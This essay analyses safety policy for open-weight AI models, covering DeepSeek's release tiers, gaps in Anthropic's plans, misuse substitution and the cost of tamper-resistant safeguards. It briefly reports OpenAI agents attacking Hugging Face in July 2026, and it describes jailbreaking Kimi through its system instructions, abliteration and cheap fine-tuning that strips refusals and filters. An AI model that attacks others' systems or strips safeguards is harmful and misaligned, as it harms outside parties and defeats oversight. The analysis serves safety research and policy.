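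Other parts of the policy resemble European and American documents, though the press accounts don't report that DeepSeek cites them. The four kinds of risk closely match those in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, except that DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The term "systemic risk" also appears in European law, which applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU. The comparison with existing open models resembles OpenAI's reasoning for gpt-oss, and the L3 rule is close to Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier of cyber capability.

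The export controls that China proposed in October may also have influenced DeepSeek's policy. Its L3 level covers models that reach the global frontier, which are the most likely to face those controls, so the policy would give the company a procedure for handling them. No public document links the policy to the proposed controls. The Fangcun and Concordia results are less likely to have prompted the policy, because DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia's assessment and was probably already working on the rules before it knew the results.

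DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to keep publishing weights, because companies choose its models partly to run them on their own machines. But a frontier model available only through DeepSeek's API would earn money that a free download might not. An L3 rating could therefore serve both safety and sales, and without the safety margin outsiders would find it hard to tell which of the two was the reason for it.

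## Why alignment strategies seldom name open-weight developers

Anthropic names no open-weight developer in its safety roadmap or in its published list of research it wants from others. Both documents support the complaint that alignment organisations plan for closed laboratories and overlook companies that publish weights. But the complaint does not apply to the whole field, since the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI, EleutherAI and Concordia AI have all produced work meant for open-weight models.

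Omitting open-weight developers matters most for misuse, because someone who wants help with a crime can pick the least protected model that is capable enough. One developer without safeguards can therefore undo much of what the others achieve.

### Whose models Anthropic's plans cover

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated on 19 October 2026, mostly sets goals for systems that the company runs itself. Anthropic wants to harden these systems against theft of model weights, investigate attacks automatically by looking for patterns across many users, and keep a closely monitored record of its own AI development. A company that publishes its weights could keep such a record before a release. After the release, it has no reason to protect the weights from theft, and it can't look for patterns among users it can't see.

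Anthropic hopes other developers "will take inspiration" from the roadmap and publish their own. However, it removed parts of the public version to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, so other companies can't copy everything. It also reports building an automated system that attacks its filters for biological weapons content. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, taking a day or two where people had taken weeks or months. Any company that ships a guard model could use such a tool, but so far Anthropic has promised only a more detailed blog post.

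Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is for outside researchers who want to know what work "AI developers will find useful". That phrase could include Meta or Moonshot, though Anthropic names neither. Some of the research would help them and some would not:

| Research direction | What it involves | Use to a developer who publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Training models well on tasks that people find hard to judge | Unmodified copies keep the results |
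| Alignment tests | Measuring whether a model tends to misbehave | The developer can run them before release |
| Monitoring | Using a second model or an internal detector to watch for harmful actions | Only the people running a copy can apply it |
| Adaptive defences | Changing safeguards in response to earlier attacks | Very little, because the developer can't see attacks on copies |
| Durable unlearning | Removing knowledge so that further training does not restore it | Directly useful, but still unsolved |

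The last direction, which Anthropic lists near the end under "Miscellaneous", is the closest to what an open-weight developer needs. Anthropic wants a model that behaves almost as if it had never seen the dangerous material, even after someone fine-tunes it to restore that knowledge.

Other Anthropic documents have the same focus. Anthropic says its alignment researchers develop methods and data for training Claude. *The Checklist*, a 2024 plan by one of the company's research leads, sets goals for Anthropic or a developer in a similar position. It defines alignment, in the narrow sense, as making sure developers can steer the systems "they deploy". Open-weight models are often deployed by people other than their developers, so a plan built on that definition leaves out everyone who runs a downloaded copy.

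Anthropic has a plan for influencing other companies. In explaining its current Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks, Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It hopes to advance the recommendations by setting an example, solving technical problems, and lobbying both directly and through industry groups. These efforts could reach open-weight developers, but none is designed specifically for them.

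### Documents written for open weights

Two documents from one company can't establish what every alignment organisation plans. Anthropic is also unusual because it releases no open-weight language models. OpenAI and Google do, so their safety teams can influence open-weight models without persuading another company.

Some of Google DeepMind's safety work depends on controlling models after release. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the work of the company's safety teams, including banning accounts, training models to refuse, and making them harder to jailbreak. Banning accounts has no effect on people who run Google's open Gemma models on their own computers, and those users can also remove the refusals.

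Several publications do name open-weight developers or give them specific advice. Casper and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, set out 16 unsolved technical problems in open-weight safety. They cite four reviews from 2024 and 2025 that had covered the same five classes of safeguard, at least in part. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, proposes rules for deciding which models to release openly. Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote their framework together.

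| Document | Who should use it | Open-weight developers named? | How it should reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's roadmap | Anthropic first, then other developers and policymakers | No | Example and policy proposals |
| Anthropic's research recommendations | Outside researchers, on behalf of AI developers | No | Published research |
| Casper and colleagues' agenda | Researchers and open-weight developers | Yes | Published research |
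| *Beyond the Binary* | Developers, evaluators and governments | Yes | Standards and policy |
| Z.ai and Concordia's framework | Open-weight developers | Yes | Direct collaboration |

The first two rows are Anthropic's general plans. The other three are works about open weights, so they would be expected to mention the developers. They show that researchers have worked on the problem, but a paper with an author from FAR.AI isn't a statement of FAR.AI's strategy. The omission is therefore well documented at Anthropic, but it has not been shown to be the rule across the field.

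Anthropic does not explain in either document why it leaves these developers out. The explanations below are inferences from how AI companies and researchers work.

### Closed laboratories get there first

A small alignment team may reasonably start where dangerous abilities first appear. Closed models lead by several months on most measures, so the first system able to help with a new kind of attack will probably be closed, and it may also cause harm before anyone releases it. The programmer and blogger antirez argues that the first serious AI incident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory, during testing or through a mistake by someone with access. He cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. On this view, open weights are among the milder risks.

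New abilities often appear in closed models first, which is a good reason to begin with closed laboratories but a much weaker reason to stop there. An ability that appears in a closed model in January may be downloadable by summer. The developer of the open model may have started pretraining before the closed model came out, and pretraining is when data filtering works best. A researcher who waits for open models to become dangerous before contacting their developers will be too late for that generation of models.

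The argument from incidents is also more about accidents than deliberate misuse. A closed laboratory can switch off an agent that escapes from a test, but it can't take back a model that a criminal has downloaded.

### Researchers know people there

Safety researchers have closer ties with some laboratories than with others. Casper said in his 2025 talk that a year earlier "frontier" AI had usually meant a few closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that today's safety frameworks grew out of the problems those models posed. The *Shallow review* lists a pilot in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for alignment. A researcher with a colleague at such a company can learn what problems it has, get access to unreleased models and argue for changes before release.

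Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so testers have less need of contacts at the developer, but contacts still matter for getting the developer to change the model. In 2026 the security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 in a week by interfering with its system instructions, and the model then gave out information on bombs and chemical weapons. CBS News reports that Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not heard back. Without a reply, Mindgard had no way to know whether Moonshot had used the warning.

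Organisations can also build the contacts they lack. Concordia has built ties with DeepSeek, whose December policy draws on a framework that Concordia co-wrote. If researchers know few people at these companies, that is partly because of earlier decisions about whom to work with.

### Downloaders can remove the safeguards

Refusal training on an open model can fail after a few minutes of fine-tuning, while the same training on a closed model works alongside filters and account bans that users can't remove. To a funder who is choosing between projects and wants lasting results, work on the closed model might therefore seem the better investment.

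This reasoning is largely right about refusals when misuse is deliberate. It is less convincing about data filtering, which resists retraining for longer, and it doesn't apply to people who don't modify their copies or don't want to remove the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety by fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Better training could help these users even if a skilled attacker could undo it.

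The weakness of current safeguards can also be a reason to do more research. In *The Open-Weight Problem*, Kim (2026) argues that people working on biological risks should give open weights at least as much attention as the closed models of Anthropic and OpenAI. She asks for more funding for safety work during pretraining, where there is little evidence but the existing results are among the most promising.

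### Published research may spread by itself

A research organisation may see no need to name Meta or Mistral if both can read its papers. The spread of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a preference-training method, supports this view. Mistral and Meta both released models trained with DPO within a year of its publication, and its adoption did not depend on a plan for reaching either company.

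DPO also made the models better at following instructions, which customers wanted anyway. Developers have been much less likely to adopt published techniques that benefit other people, such as TAR and tampering tests. To get these adopted, an organisation probably has to do more than publish them. It might run the test for the developer, pay for the computing, or persuade a regulator or customer to ask for the result.

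A paper can also leave out details that another company would need. Developers seldom describe their data filters in enough detail to copy, and Anthropic's public roadmap has redactions. Developers often have good reasons for secrecy, but other companies then can't learn the whole technique from what is published.

### Sanctions, chips and distillation

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and American organisations face growing risks in working with them. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that a White House official accused Moonshot in July 2026 of improperly using American models to build Kimi K3. The alleged technique is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions on Chinese companies that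 do this. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling their models. China rejects the claims.

An American research group might therefore worry that a partner could come under sanctions mid-project, or that critics would accuse the group of helping a rival power. Chinese developers also have reason to doubt Anthropic's motives when it offers advice, because it wants the US to block sales of advanced chips to China.

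These risks apply mainly to private cooperation, such as sharing unpublished methods or sending staff. They don't prevent anyone from publishing a filter, testing downloaded weights or writing recommendations that name Alibaba. They also don't explain why strategies omit Meta, which is American, or Mistral, which is French. CAISI has tested Chinese models and published the results, so American institutions can do useful work on these models without a partnership.

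### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The same dispute produced the best-known public defence of open weights. American officials were considering measures against Chinese models after Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, and technology companies responded by signing *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. The first 25 signatories included Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, but no Chinese AI developers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI had signed by 27 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 signatories by 2 August.

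The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. On safety, they argue mainly that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a wide community can find weaknesses that a closed company's staff would miss. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

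They ask policymakers to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid premature restrictions. They do not commit to filtering data, testing for tampering or any other safeguard. They rely on outside researchers to develop protections, but do not explain how those protections would get into the next model or into copies people already have.

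Amodei replied three days later for Anthropic, which had not signed. He opposed a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He was more worried that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI for military use or repression, whether or not they published the weights.

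To address misuse, he proposed mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worried that an attacker could make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence took years.

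Open research has helped both the people who build safeguards and the people who remove them. Other teams could check *Deep Ignorance* and TAR because the models were public, but the discovery of how refusals work inside a model also led to abliteration. The letter is therefore right that openness helps researchers study safeguards, though as Amodei says, this doesn't settle who benefits more. His proposal to test each model is better than assuming the answer, provided that testers retrain the weights as an attacker would.

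His proposal would also apply by law to open-weight developers, whether or not a research organisation had named them. But he acknowledges that testing would have to be global, which would require China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would be in danger too.

### How one unprotected model affects the rest

If Kimi won't help attackers, they can switch to an equally good model that will. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that the computer scientist Ion Stoica makes this point against American restrictions. Once capable models are freely available, Stoica argues, limiting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. Özcan and colleagues describe the same weakness in voluntary rules, since one company can freely publish a kind of model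 that another considers too dangerous to release.

Suppose three developers filter hazardous biology out of their training data and release equally capable open models on 1 January. On 1 April, a fourth developer releases an equally capable open model trained on unfiltered data, which includes the knowledge the others lack. The first three developers' filtering has then delayed attackers by three months at most.

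The delay is shorter if attackers can restore the knowledge in one of the January models. As a formula, it is

$$D = \min(L, R)$$

where $L$ is the time until an equally capable unprotected model appears, and $R$ is the time an attacker needs to undo the protection on an existing one. If $L$ is three months and $R$ is two weeks, the filtering buys two weeks.

Suppose instead that the filters hold, and that a fifth developer plans to release an equally capable unfiltered model on 1 June. Persuading only the fifth developer to filter would not lengthen the delay, because attackers could already use the fourth developer's April model. Persuading only the fourth would lengthen it from three months to five. To delay misuse, it is therefore most valuable to reach the developer that would otherwise release the first capable unprotected model. An alignment strategy written only for the most careful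 laboratories leaves that developer out.

Real attackers don't switch models so easily. Some use whatever model they already know, and some lack the hardware for a model with trillions of parameters. Safeguards can still stop these attackers. The fourth developer's model may also be as good overall but worse at biology. The formula is an upper limit for a well-informed attacker, and protection against careless attackers may last longer.

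The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Three months is long enough to fix many software flaws if developers learn about them and users install the updates, but Amodei expects a defence against a new virus to take years. The delay begins again with each new generation of models, so filtering by the leading developers can still help defenders stay slightly ahead.

### Ordinary users don't get the worst model

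Substitution has much less effect on honest users. A hospital that chooses a well-aligned model benefits from its alignment training even if another company's model is deceptive or careless. If one developer improves a model used by a million people, all of them can benefit whether or not its competitors improve theirs.

Many people already depend on models from the developers missing from Anthropic's plans. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight. The ranking covers one marketplace and measures text processed, so it doesn't show these models' share of all AI use, but it is good evidence that alignment work limited to American closed models would miss many users.

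One technique that seems well suited to open-weight developers is alignment pretraining, in which a developer adds more text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data. In experiments Kim describes, this reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Adding the text only in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to a nearly finished model.

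Kim suggests that such alignment might be harder for an attacker to remove than ordinary refusals, but that hasn't been established for leading models. It hardly matters to an honest user, though, whether an attacker could remove it from another copy.

The distinction is less clear for agents, which act on other people's systems. A badly aligned agent can damage the network of a company that chose a safer model for itself. The company can partly protect itself by limiting what outside agents may do, but it can't improve their training.

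### Proposals for reaching these developers

Casper and colleagues' agenda is the most complete technical proposal, covering the five classes of safeguard in their survey. In his talk, Casper describes a form of staged deployment in which the developer publishes part of a model and keeps some layers on its own servers. Users could adapt the public part, while the developer could still withdraw access to the rest. He says researchers have yet to make this secure, efficient and competitive.

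The agenda covers only technical work, so it leaves out acceptable-use policies, customer checks and incident reporting. It describes techniques for researchers to develop, but a company still needs a reason to use them.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which the amount of access depends on evidence that the developer can control the risks. A company could publish the weights of a weak model immediately and restrict a more dangerous one. DeepSeek's policy now applies a similar idea. They also give roles to funders, investors and the platforms that distribute models. An investor or a hosting site could ask for test results from a company that ignores academic papers. But there is no common standard, so if one site requires a tampering test, the developer can use another that doesn't.

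Shared filters and tests would lower each company's costs. Researchers have already published filtering code, tampering tests and guard models that any developer can use. The public investment in datasets and evaluation frameworks requested in the July letter could support more of this work. A shared biology filter would still need experts to maintain it and a way to keep its detailed rules from attackers.

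Amodei mentions a newer method that could make filtering more attractive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train a model so that each kind of dangerous knowledge collects in a separate module, which the developer can switch off. Most of them work at AE Studio, an AI company, and they collaborated with Anthropic. A developer could presumably delete the hazardous modules from the public weights and keep them in a version for approved users, without having to train two models.

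*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that one such model could approximate several models, each trained without a different category of data. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters. Leading open-weight models have hundreds of times as many, so the result may not hold for them. Anthropic adds that the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how they performed on real tasks, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too mixed up with general knowledge to separate. The company has not used the method in Claude.

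Chinese evaluators can reach Chinese developers more directly. Concordia and Fangcun AI, which have both tested DeepSeek's models, can discuss results with local companies without many of the political problems an American group would face. Foreign organisations could help by publishing tests that Chinese evaluators can run. The evaluators would have more influence if they tested models before release and included retraining in their tests, which neither did in the DeepSeek studies.

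### What a tamper-resistant safeguard would have to cost

Several of these proposals depend on making harmful retraining expensive, but computing keeps getting cheaper. A safeguard that is too expensive to remove today may be affordable to remove in three years, and the published weights will still be available.

Suppose a developer wants to stop anyone with a computing budget of $10,000 for three years. If the cost of a given attack falls by a factor of $d$ each year, removing the safeguard today must cost at least

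$$C = 10{,}000 \times d^{3}$$

dollars. If costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, the safeguard must cost about $27,000 to remove now. If better training methods bring the factor to 4, it must cost $640,000. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filters at less than $100, so even the easier target is more than 270 times higher.

Larger models could narrow the gap because each retraining step costs more. A model with 700 billion parameters is about 100 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models, so if an attacker needed the same number of steps, the cost would rise from $100 to roughly $10,000. That is enough today but not in three years. For the cost to reach $640,000, it would have to grow nearly as fast as the square of the model's size.

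The early evidence is mixed. In Glarou and Jaggi's small models, the advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew with model size, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which would help an attacker. Nobody has shown how the effort needed for an attack changes in models as large as those from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

Any such safeguard also offers limited protection, because an attacker won't spend more on removing it than on training a similar model without it. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about $4 million of computing at $2 per processor-hour. If the cost of matching it fell fourfold each year, it would be about $62,500 after three years. By then, even a perfect safeguard on gpt-oss could not protect against someone with that much money, the necessary expertise and suitable data.

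New safeguards also take time to develop, and they won't delay a determined attacker for long until every developer of a sufficiently capable model adopts them. If that takes two years, computing costs will have fallen again. But computing is only one of an attacker's expenses. Good training data for hazardous biology could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a biological attack also requires a laboratory and people with practical skills. Someone who can pay for all of that is unlikely to give up over another $10,000 of computing.
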